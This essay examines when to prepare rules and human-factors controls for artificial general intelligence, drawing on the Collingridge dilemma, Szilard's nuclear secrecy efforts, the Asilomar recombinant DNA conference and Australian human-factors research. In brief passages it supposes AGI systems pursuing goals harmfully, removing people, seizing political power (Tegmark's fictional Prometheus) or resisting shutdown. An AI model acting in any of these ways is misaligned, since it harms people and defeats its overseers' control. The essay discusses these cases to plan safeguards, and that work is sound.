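# When to set the agenda for governing and designing artificial general intelligence

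## The question of when to prepare for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most intellectual work at or above human level across many fields. Several companies are trying to build it. A regulator who thinks they may succeed has to decide whether to start work now on rules, staff and tests or wait until there is a system to examine. Researchers who study how people and machines work together face the same decision about their own time. An early start gives them all time to prepare, but for a system they know little about. If they wait, they will know more, but companies, customers and governments may by then depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

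The question of when to prepare for a new technology is older than AI. Scholars of technology were arguing about it by 1980, using cars, nuclear power and pollution as examples, and much of the vocabulary policymakers now apply to AI comes from that argument.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ enough to affect policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight in current use. The study's own definition covers systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions variously require that a system match a typical worker in most professions, outperform the best experts at virtually every cognitive task, or be able to automate nearly all AI research.

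Transformative AI differs from AGI. It is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however it works. A collection of narrow systems could be transformative without any of them being AGI, and an AGI that had never left the company that built it would not yet be transformative.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also describe planning exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

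Some scholars think that AGI is already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, do have it. They compared AI with an individual person. No person knows everything or masters every task, so in their view AGI need not either. Johnson, who described the argument in a piece for the University of California, lists three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models had already reached the lower two.

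*Nature* also published a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who expanded it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI, which used to be flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. A high score on a known test is weak evidence of that competence, because very different processes can produce the same answers. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back and the models tended to give a confident verdict. They also fault models for struggling with long tasks. Later systems have weakened that criticism considerably since early 2026, but the objection about meaning does not depend on how good any particular model is.

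More test results are unlikely to end this dispute, since the two sides disagree about what the tests measure. A government that plans to act "when AGI arrives" therefore has no agreed event to wait for, but it may not need one. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion could appear before AI meets any definition of AGI, which is a reason to prepare for particular abilities and worry less about whether a system counts as AGI.

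### Three ways of acting early

People who want governments to act early on AGI may want them to set an agenda, build capacity or adopt a binding rule. These actions differ greatly in how burdensome they are and how easy they are to undo.

An agenda is an agreed but non-binding list of questions, research tasks and decisions to prepare. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, provides material for one by sorting research into work on what problems advanced AI poses, who could act and with what levers, and what they ought to do. Producing such a review takes researchers some time, and they can drop any question that turns out to be badly posed.

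Capacity means the staff, information, testing facilities and legal powers that a body needs before it can regulate well. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are examples, since both help their governments evaluate AI systems. Capacity costs more than an agenda and takes longer to prepare. If the need never appears, a government can close a testing body and lose money and trained staff, but no company will have had to redesign a product because of the mistake.

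A binding rule is a legal duty or prohibition backed by a penalty. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the scientific report of that name, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's enforcement powers. Firms start spending on compliance before such a date, and some build their products around the rule. Legislators must then pass another law to correct an error, and those who have adapted to the first law may oppose the change.

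Many objections to early action are objections to early rules. For example, too little is known about AGI to write detailed duties for its developers, but that should not stop anyone from listing the unknowns and paying people to study them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify the change. Later they can see the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and others have since called it the Collingridge dilemma.

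Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but they had no way of predicting air pollution, the trouble with leaded petrol or the drain on oil supplies. By the time Collingridge wrote, these effects were obvious but hard to fix quickly. Technologies come to depend on one another as they spread, so changing one means changing many.

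British politicians were already concerned about cars in July 1908, when the House of Lords debated the dust that motor traffic threw over roadside cottages (Hansard, 1908). A Royal Commission had confirmed the nuisance and suggested altering the cars, treating the roads and regulating speed. These were sensible responses to a harm people could see, but the harms in Collingridge's example were not yet visible.

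Most attempts to escape the dilemma look for better forecasts, an approach Collingridge thought hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, and he described choices about new technology as decisions under ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised expecting mistakes and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. With such a decision, people can discover a mistake and repair the damage quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage in the meantime.

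According to Genus and Stirling, this meant in practice that Collingridge favoured many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs wherever the cost of a remedy was unknown. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. He accepted that a society that avoids very large installations to stay flexible gives up economies of scale.

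Croy argues that Collingridge cannot say how much is worth giving up to keep a technology easy to correct. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. If prediction is impossible, a developer choosing between two designs cannot tell which will be cheaper to correct, or whether the likely mistakes are serious enough to justify the expense. Advice to keep options open has a similar weakness, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and what matters is whether the desirable ones remain.

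Croy's solution is to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, but engineers could foresee far more of its effects than anyone could have foreseen for the car of 1908. When people know very little, he recommends pursuing varied approaches and making sure some are easy to correct. This rule is weaker than Collingridge's and easier to defend. It also makes early study more valuable, because even partial foresight improves the choice of approaches.

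Parson, a professor of environmental law, offers a different criticism based on the historical record. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of factory may emit a known pollutant, which regulators already know how to limit. Control usually lags behind the technology and then catches up, but Parson counts this as success only if the damage during the lag is gradual and reversible.

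Parson also discusses civil aviation and nuclear power, where experts struggle to calculate the chance of a rare disaster, but strong control makes up for this limited knowledge. A fairly small number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers build in several layers of protection, and almost everyone agrees that strict safety is necessary. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but Parson counts it among the successes, while conceding that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short a test.

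This reassurance offers little comfort about AI. Parson groups AI with synthetic biology and nanotechnology among the technologies that are hardest to manage, because one name covers many activities whose risks depend on how people use them. A rule based on such a name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Parson mentions laws against cloning and stem-cell research that scientists could easily avoid through small advances in technique. The disagreement over what counts as AGI suggests that a law based on that term would have the same problem.

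*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions the assumption that early knowledge of a technology must be knowledge of its consequences. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, and outsiders can examine that purpose long before they can measure any effects. AGI fits this description unusually well, since OpenAI defined it in its charter. People can ask whether AGI is a good goal, and under what conditions, without knowing when anyone will reach it.

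*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two practical ways around the problem of timing. One is flexible regulation, which adapts as understanding improves. The other is early study of the different futures a technology might bring, including how people in those futures might react to a given rule. The two complement each other, because flexible regulators still need some idea of what to look for.

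### Lock-in, speed and evidence

Path dependence means that early choices, in technology or in law, tend to become hard to reverse. In technology, it is much the same as the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling describe one way it happens, drawing on Collingridge's work on energy. Planners forecast generous growth in demand, so they build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct and investment in efficiency looks riskier, so the planners build again, without anyone having decided to rule out the alternatives.

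This is a reason to act before companies and customers settle into a pattern, but laws also become entrenched. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* lists regulation, along with social norms and market positions, as an area where early choices become hard to change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can set systems on a course that later regulation struggles to correct, and it recommends including provisions for revision and withdrawal in a policy from the beginning. There are precedents for this concern. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate activity in cyberspace reached too far. Path dependence alone therefore can't determine whether to act early, because it makes mistakes harder to correct whether policymakers act too early or too late, especially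 when the measure is a detailed rule.

The pacing problem is that legal institutions cannot change as fast as technology does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits the term to the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues, and treats the problem as worsening the Collingridge dilemma. The two are easy to confuse, but a parliament that could pass a law in a week would solve only the pacing problem, because it would still not know what the law should say.

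The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. It arises because AI systems gain abilities faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. The phrase comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, identifies the dilemma as one of the fundamental challenges for policymakers, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Sarma and colleagues report that the first edition, from January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI had moved faster than an annual report could follow.

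Waiting for better evidence is not always the safer choice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when harm spreads rapidly through a connected system, early action may prevent it even if based on poor information, while better-informed action may come too late to have any effect. The paper says this could apply to AI, but the strength of the argument depends on whether harm from AI would spread that way.

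Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a proposed rule is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm, and a year of study would reveal which. Adopting it permanently today is worth 1 unit on average (half of 10 minus half of 8). Waiting, and adopting it only if the study is favourable, is worth 5 (half of 10) before any loss from the delay. The option value is therefore 4, and waiting is better than permanent adoption if the year's delay loses less than that. If legislators could instead repeal a bad rule quickly, so that it did only 2 units of harm, adopting it at once would be worth 4, and waiting would be better only if the delay lost less than 1.

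The easier a measure is to undo, the weaker the case for delaying it. This is Collingridge's advice in numerical form, and Croy's objection applies here too, because nobody has reliable figures for the calculation early in a technology's life. Collingridge also called time itself a "powerful closer of options". Doing nothing does not keep every option open, because companies keep building while a regulator waits, and customers keep adapting to what they have built.

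## Two earlier attempts to act first: nuclear secrecy and the Asilomar conference

Physicists in the 1930s and biologists in the 1970s each tried to control a danger before anyone had shown that it was real. The physicists wanted to keep discoveries about uranium from Nazi Germany, and the biologists feared that splicing genes might create a new disease. In 2015 Katja Grace studied both episodes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, to see what people preparing for AI could learn from them.

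### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany for Britain, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, and each of those struck another atom, the reactions would double in number at each step and release a vast amount of energy. Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and had the government keep it secret, warning that the idea might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

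Historians differ on what the patent was for. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 article based on the physicists' papers and interviews, describes it as an attempt to control how others used the work. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks Szilard wanted British officials to take notice and pay for research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, leaves the question open and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military.

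The text of the patent helps explain why. According to Wellerstein, it describes neither a bomb nor a workable reactor. Szilard's first example was a chain of reactions between carbon and beryllium that would not have grown, and it relied on a particle made of two neutrons that nobody had observed. He also described a reaction that would grow, but he knew of no element that could sustain one. Scientists did not discover fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that made the bomb possible, until December 1938. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the idea.

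Szilard's early thinking was more useful than the patent. When he heard about fission, he saw almost at once that physicists had to measure whether each split released more than one neutron on average. Five years of study had prepared him to recognise the danger, even though he had been wrong about how it would arise. This supports starting an agenda early. The patent was a legal measure tied to a particular mechanism, which turned out to be the wrong one.

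### The failed pact of 1939

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi of Columbia University was preparing to look for those neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep any positive result quiet, and Fermi did not. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

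Frédéric Joliot led a rival group in Paris. MIRI's summary correctly says that Szilard's secrecy campaign largely ended when Joliot refused to hold back a paper, but the correspondence between the two men shows how weak the first request was. Szilard described his letter of 2 February as "merely a precaution". He wrote that physicists in America had reached no conclusion about secrecy and promised to send a cable if they did. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

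A detailed proposal arrived on 31 March, in a cable from Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The Columbia group had already agreed to delay its own papers, and two leading British physicists soon backed the plan. Joliot's team replied that the idea was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported in February that uranium released neutrons. Szilard answered that the report concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot decided to publish anyway.

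Weart gives several further reasons for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group might have lost funding for work on nuclear power if others had published first. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Joliot himself explained the refusal in a letter to Szilard later that April, saying that articles in France and abroad had already made the energy implications clear. He accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. Szilard's plan deliberately left out laboratories in the dictatorships.

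The French group's next paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps one in the Soviet Union, to this paper. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives a reason to doubt that silence would have prevented them. Once news of fission was out, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. The pact might have gained some time, but probably not much.

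### What later secrecy achieved

Szilard kept asking colleagues to hold back individual papers. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord's account makes that seem less likely, because Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite, a form of carbon, in an American journal in 1940, and scientists in the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed.

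American physicists accepted general censorship of fission research in the summer of 1940. In June two physicists at Berkeley published research on a step toward making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission without government help. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, which was before Germany defeated France.

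This secrecy had mixed results. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Ord recounts that the secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that America was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

Secrecy also became permanent, although its founders expected it to be temporary. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' self-censorship developed in stages into military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. Even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Its persistence is the kind of path dependence that critics of early rules fear.

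Szilard's best-known success, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he prepared with Albert Einstein, led to a government committee on uranium. This early capacity was largely nominal. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent only $15 million before its major expansion in 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. The committee's chairman filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to his scientists. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the committee.

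### A moratorium that held

The biologists' case began with an experiment by Paul Berg at Stanford. In 1972 Berg's group joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into living *E. coli* next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg stopped after talking to colleagues.

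A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting where he spoke voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. According to slides by Baltimore (2022), one of the biologists involved, the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg telephoned a few people and formed a committee that the Academy later made official.

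In July 1974 this committee published what became known as the Berg letter. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments with DNA from animal tumour viruses. It asked only for care in other work with animal DNA. The pause was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and an international conference would discuss the question. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists, but nobody broke the moratorium, which it calls the first voluntary one in the history of science.

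Three differences explain why this appeal worked when Szilard's had failed. Its signers were some of the most respected molecular biologists of the time, whereas Szilard had neither a job nor a home when he wrote to Joliot. The Berg letter was also public, so every laboratory knew what the others had been asked to do. And the signers asked for less, since biologists could go on publishing and had to give up only a few kinds of experiment until the conference met.

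### Rules that were built to loosen

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers, journalists and government officials. Many arrived with no idea how to agree on the risks. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that a talk on the last evening had a strong effect. In it, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. The next day the participants voted overwhelmingly for the organisers' recommendations, although the eminent biologists James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against them.

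The recommendations matched types of experiment to four levels of precaution, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and ruled out some other experiments for the time being. Some precautions were physical equipment and procedures that kept organisms inside the laboratory, while others were biological, such as using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside it.

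The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Congress had passed no law, but any laboratory that took NIH money had to comply or risk losing its grant, which made the guidelines nearly binding for universities. Companies did not have to comply, but followed the guidelines anyway.

The guidelines started out strict because so little was known. They banned some experiments and required rigorous containment for others. Their designers planned regular reviews from the start, and the NIH had a standing body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, to advise on changes. Scientists then made a great many recombinant organisms under these precautions, and over several years nothing serious went wrong. They also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the new organisms were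 less unusual than they had seemed. As this evidence accumulated, the NIH relaxed its requirements. By 2010 it had revised the guidelines nearly 30 times.

The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers had believed, so one of the main safeguards had been weaker than planned. The guidelines were loosened anyway, because the organisms were doing no harm.

The rules on recombinant DNA became much lighter. In 1995 Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the conference's organisers, wrote that most of the experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. Berg told Grace that the general guidelines had withered away and that the committee now mainly oversaw gene therapy, but the Harvard geneticist George Church said that experiments still needed approval. The physicists had also expected their restrictions to be temporary, but the biologists had assigned a committee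 to review theirs.

### Who decided, and what they left out

Critics object that the people who wrote the rules also wanted to do the experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own work was safe but accepted that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had first challenged Berg, admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had threatened his research. Critics also complained that the organisers had left out relevant experts in health and the environment.

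The procedure also drew complaints. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, and they edited the statement after participants insisted on one. They also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Cohen said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak.

Berg argued that the many journalists present kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal. That answers the charge of secrecy, but the scientists were not impartial, since many of them wanted to avoid outside regulation. Outsiders did get a say later in at least one place. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

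Critics also object to the conference's narrow agenda. David Baltimore opened it by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. Berg later explained that participants had no control over germ warfare and that a wider ethical debate would have distracted them from the immediate hazard. Both men think the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and they point out that a similar approach failed for stem cells, where the dispute was largely about values. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the method suits only some problems, and AGI raises questions about jobs and political power that laboratory tests cannot settle.

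Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that the conference also ignored commercial uses. This mattered less for safety than he feared, because companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. But Berg believed that commerce did affect politics, because Congress lost interest in banning the research once it looked profitable. He advised publicly funded scientists to seek agreement with the public before their work looks profitable.

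Some critics thought the precautions were unnecessary because the feared organisms never appeared. The pause also delayed useful research. Grace replies that a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions even if the catastrophe never happens, and finds no strong evidence on whether the scientists of 1975 should have known better. Whether or not the danger was real, the new rules had one benefit. Researchers from other fields had been entering biology with little training in handling microbes, and the rules forced them to learn.

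### How far the comparison with AGI holds

The scientists at Asilomar acted before anyone had shown that the danger was real, but the experiments they worried about were already possible. Grace looked for signs that the conference had prepared for anything fifteen years or more ahead and found almost none. Baltimore recalled that people had little interest in dangers more than five years away. The conference is therefore a precedent for acting on weak evidence about a technology that exists, but it offers little guidance on preparing for one that may be decades away. Szilard's work in 1934 is a closer precedent for such preparation, which is why AI Impacts, a research group, included his patent in its list of early efforts to reduce risk.

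The biologists could also learn quickly. If laboratories run 10,000 similar, independent experiments without an accident, they can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an accident in each is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher chance would probably have produced at least one. After only five experiments without an accident, the chance could still be as high as 45 per cent. Developers can run many small tests of an AI system, but they may learn little about a stronger system by testing a weak one, and nobody could release thousands of AGIs to see how often accidents happen. Rules for AGI could be designed to loosen as the biologists' rules did, but the evidence for loosening them might take a long time to gather.

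Containment was also fairly simple in 1975. Biologists already knew about gloves, quarantine and weakened strains, and a bacterium can be useful to research without ever leaving the laboratory. An AGI that its owner kept sealed off would be worth much less. Partial containment may not be enough. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

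The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that agreement was easier in the 1970s because the field was small and scientists faced less competition and commercial pressure. AGI may have few developers at the frontier, which would help, but they are rivals with large sums at stake. Calls to slow AI development therefore face the same condition that Joliot set in 1939, that every laboratory able to do the work must take part. The race that drove the bomb project may not recur, however, because, as Ord notes, the new technologies are not themselves weapons and the world is not on the brink of total war.

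These two cases also can't show how often early action succeeds. People remember them because they were dramatic, and MIRI chose them because they seemed relevant to AI. Warnings that came to nothing, or that nobody heeded, leave fewer records. *On Asilomars*, a post for Stanford Law School, counts at least two times that scientists paused their research until a meeting could sort out the issues, with a few other contenders. Asilomar shows that scientists could agree on precautions and later relax them, but not whether the precautions would have stopped a dangerous organism, because they were never tested against one.

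## The human-factors programme to design controls before AGI exists

Since 2019 a small group of researchers, most of them based in Australia, has been trying to work out the dangers of AGI and have controls ready before anyone builds it. The scientists at Asilomar did not attempt this. The group works in human factors and ergonomics (HFE), the discipline that fits systems to the people who work in and live with them. HFE researchers usually study control rooms, aircraft and roads, where they can watch people at work and learn from accidents. They can do neither with AGI, so they have had to invent hypothetical systems to study.

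### Three sets of controls

Paul Salmon, Peter Hancock and Tony Carden argued for an early start on designing controls in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2019 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They thought AGI would almost certainly arrive eventually, and cited estimates that ran from 2029 to the end of the century. They warned that a very capable system might, without any malice, reach its goal in a way its designers had never thought to forbid. For example, an AGI told to prevent HIV might kill everyone who carried the virus. Many of the controls that work on people depend on emotions and moral values, and an AGI could do harm without having either.

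The three men wanted work to begin immediately on three sets of controls. The first would apply to developers, to make sure they build safe systems. The second would be inside the AGI and include common sense, morals and rules for making decisions. The third would surround the AGI and include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure. To find out what was missing, researchers would model the existing controls in some setting, add the likely behaviour of an AGI and look for hazards. They would then design new controls and run the model again to see whether the hazards had gone.

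Some of these controls would become binding rules if a government adopted them, but the article only set an agenda for research and testing.

Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, next examined which HFE methods could be used for this work. Their example was Prometheus, a fictional AGI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which is built in secret and whose owners use it to make money and then to take political power. They considered fifteen categories of method and concluded that every one could contribute to the design of such a system, although some methods would need extending. This gave developers little help in deciding where to begin, and in 2023 Salmon was still saying that the field urgently needed to clarify which methods to use and at what stage.

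The group's definition of AGI is demanding. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a page about the project from Salmon's university, the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, describes systems that can perform every intellectual task that people can.

### Why HFE researchers want to start early

One reason to design controls early is that changes cost more later. An engineer can move a switch on a drawing of a cockpit in a few minutes. Once the aircraft is in service, the same change means refitting every cockpit, rewriting the manuals and retraining the pilots. This is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma applied to a single product. The group also shares the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that once AGI exists, it may be too late to add any controls.

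The other reason is that HFE researchers see accidents as products of a whole "sociotechnical system" of people, machines, organisations and rules. Each part can work as its designer intended while the combination is dangerous. A driver whose car steers itself well on a clear road may stop watching, then crash when conditions change. Checking the software and the driver separately would miss the problem. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) criticises a standard engineering technique, failure mode and effects analysis, for examining components and their failures in isolation.

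If they are right, a safe AGI also needs suitable laws, training, supervision and emergency procedures, most of which take a long time to put in place. Gemma Read, a colleague of Salmon's, argues that governments and regulators should develop alongside the technology, so that nobody has to fit new technology into old institutions. She takes this idea from sociotechnical theory, whose founders wanted organisations to design their technical and social arrangements together.

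Designing early could also lock in the wrong design. To guard against this, Neville Stanton, an emeritus professor at the University of Southampton and another member of the group, recommends that designers specify as little as they can at the start and leave room to adapt, because users' needs change unpredictably. He also wants organisations to introduce AGI in small steps, monitor each one and be able to reverse it if the risks get out of control. Collingridge similarly recommended decisions that are easy to correct. This advice suits a product that its owner can withdraw, but would be harder to follow with a system that others could copy or that resisted being switched off.

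### Ten researchers and three questions

In 2023 Salmon and nine other HFE researchers each answered three questions about AGI, and Salmon collected the answers into a joint paper. The questions were what the main risks are, which HFE concepts matter most in developing and running an AGI, and how HFE can help make one safe, ethical and usable. Each contributor had an unenforced guideline of 500 words for all three answers. They wrote independently and could afterwards make only small corrections, such as to spelling and grammar, so they could not adjust their views to match their colleagues'.

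Most of them took the risks very seriously. Salmon feared that a well-intentioned AGI could cause a catastrophe simply by doing what its designers had asked. Read said an AGI might decide that people were the cause of the world's problems and remove them, or might look after them so well that they lost their sense of purpose. Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo in Canada thought the risk came from people, because an AGI would learn from them and could pick up their hatred and prejudice as well as their kindness.

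They also broadly agreed on what HFE researchers should do. Several wanted them to work with AI developers from the start and publish where computer scientists would read their work. Burns thought the discipline was already behind and could not wait for an invitation. Many of the ten named teamwork between people and AI as an important subject. Another was situation awareness, knowing what is going on around you well enough to act on it.

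They disagreed about whether AGI was coming. Stanton noted that predictions ranged from 50 or 100 years to never. Scott McLean of the University of the Sunshine Coast had been sceptical, but after the chatbots of 2023 he thought AGI might be possible, though still a long way off. Both still wanted HFE researchers to prepare. Stanton reasoned that the discipline could help most before anyone used an AGI, so a distant date left more time for useful work.

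Stanton's argument supports starting early no matter when AGI arrives, provided the work stays useful as the technology changes. Research on why people trust machines too much would probably still be useful in thirty years, but a detailed plan for supervising one imagined product might not be.

Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University did not think AGI was possible. She thought that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that trying to copy human abilities wastes effort. She preferred narrow systems that do one thing well and take over dull, dirty or dangerous work. She compared these systems to dogs, which may be good at finding drugs or bombs but not both. Developers have since put most of their effort into general-purpose models instead. But her proposals for dividing work between people and machines do not depend on her doubts about AGI, and would also apply to those models.

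Missy Cummings of George Mason University was more worried about people who believed AGI had already arrived. Some drivers had climbed into the back seats of Teslas that still needed their supervision. Cummings expected that someone would eventually trust ChatGPT's medical advice because it had once answered a minor question well, and would die after following it. She called ChatGPT brittle and often wrong, which describes the models of 2023 better than current ones. But overtrust can persist as systems improve, because people who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it.

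Hancock had helped start the programme but doubted it would make much difference. Companies follow HFE's advice when it helps them make money, he wrote, and easily discard it when they think it will reduce their returns. HFE has its influence mainly through professional design standards, which take a long time to write, and he expected AGI to develop too fast for them. An earlier start would give the standards more time, but someone would still need the power to make companies follow them.

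The joint paper reports a clear consensus that AGI could be a significant threat to human health and wellbeing. This overstates the agreement, since Cooke thought that even a true AGI would bring risks no different from those of guns, planes and social media. HFE researchers can also be expected to think HFE is important. Seven of the ten contributors, including Salmon, had worked on the group's earlier papers about AGI. Two of the other three (Burns, Cooke and Cummings) were the most sceptical about AGI itself, so a different list of contributors might have produced a different balance of opinion.

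A collection of invited opinions can show what positions experts hold and why, but not how common those positions are in the discipline. These contributors also did not debate their answers, so readers can't tell which ones would survive criticism. The joint paper is more useful as a source of research questions, and its writers hoped it would serve as one.

### Breaking an imagined aircraft

Opinions about AGI in general are hard to test or turn into designs. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* and found this problem throughout. Few studies specified what an AGI would do or where it would work, and few used formal models to look for risks. The group therefore began to imagine particular AGI systems in detail and search them for weaknesses.

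One was an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) examined it with Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes, which analysts use to look for things in a system that could fail. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) added a second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork-Broken Links, to look for information that could fail to arrive.

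Work domain analysis describes what a system is for and what it needs, without saying who does each job. Analysts usually arrange the description in five levels. From top to bottom, these are the system's purposes, the values and priorities people use to judge it, the functions it has to perform, the processes its equipment makes possible, and the physical objects. Lines connect each item to the items below that it depends on and the items above that it supports. Readers can follow the lines down from an item to see how the system achieves it, or up to see why it is needed.

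*Work Domain Analysis*, a report by Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan for Australia's defence science organisation, illustrates the method with a home. In a simple version, the boiler is an object and heating water is a process. Hot water helps to warm the rooms, which is a function. Warm rooms serve the value of comfort, and comfort supports the home's purpose of giving people somewhere to live.

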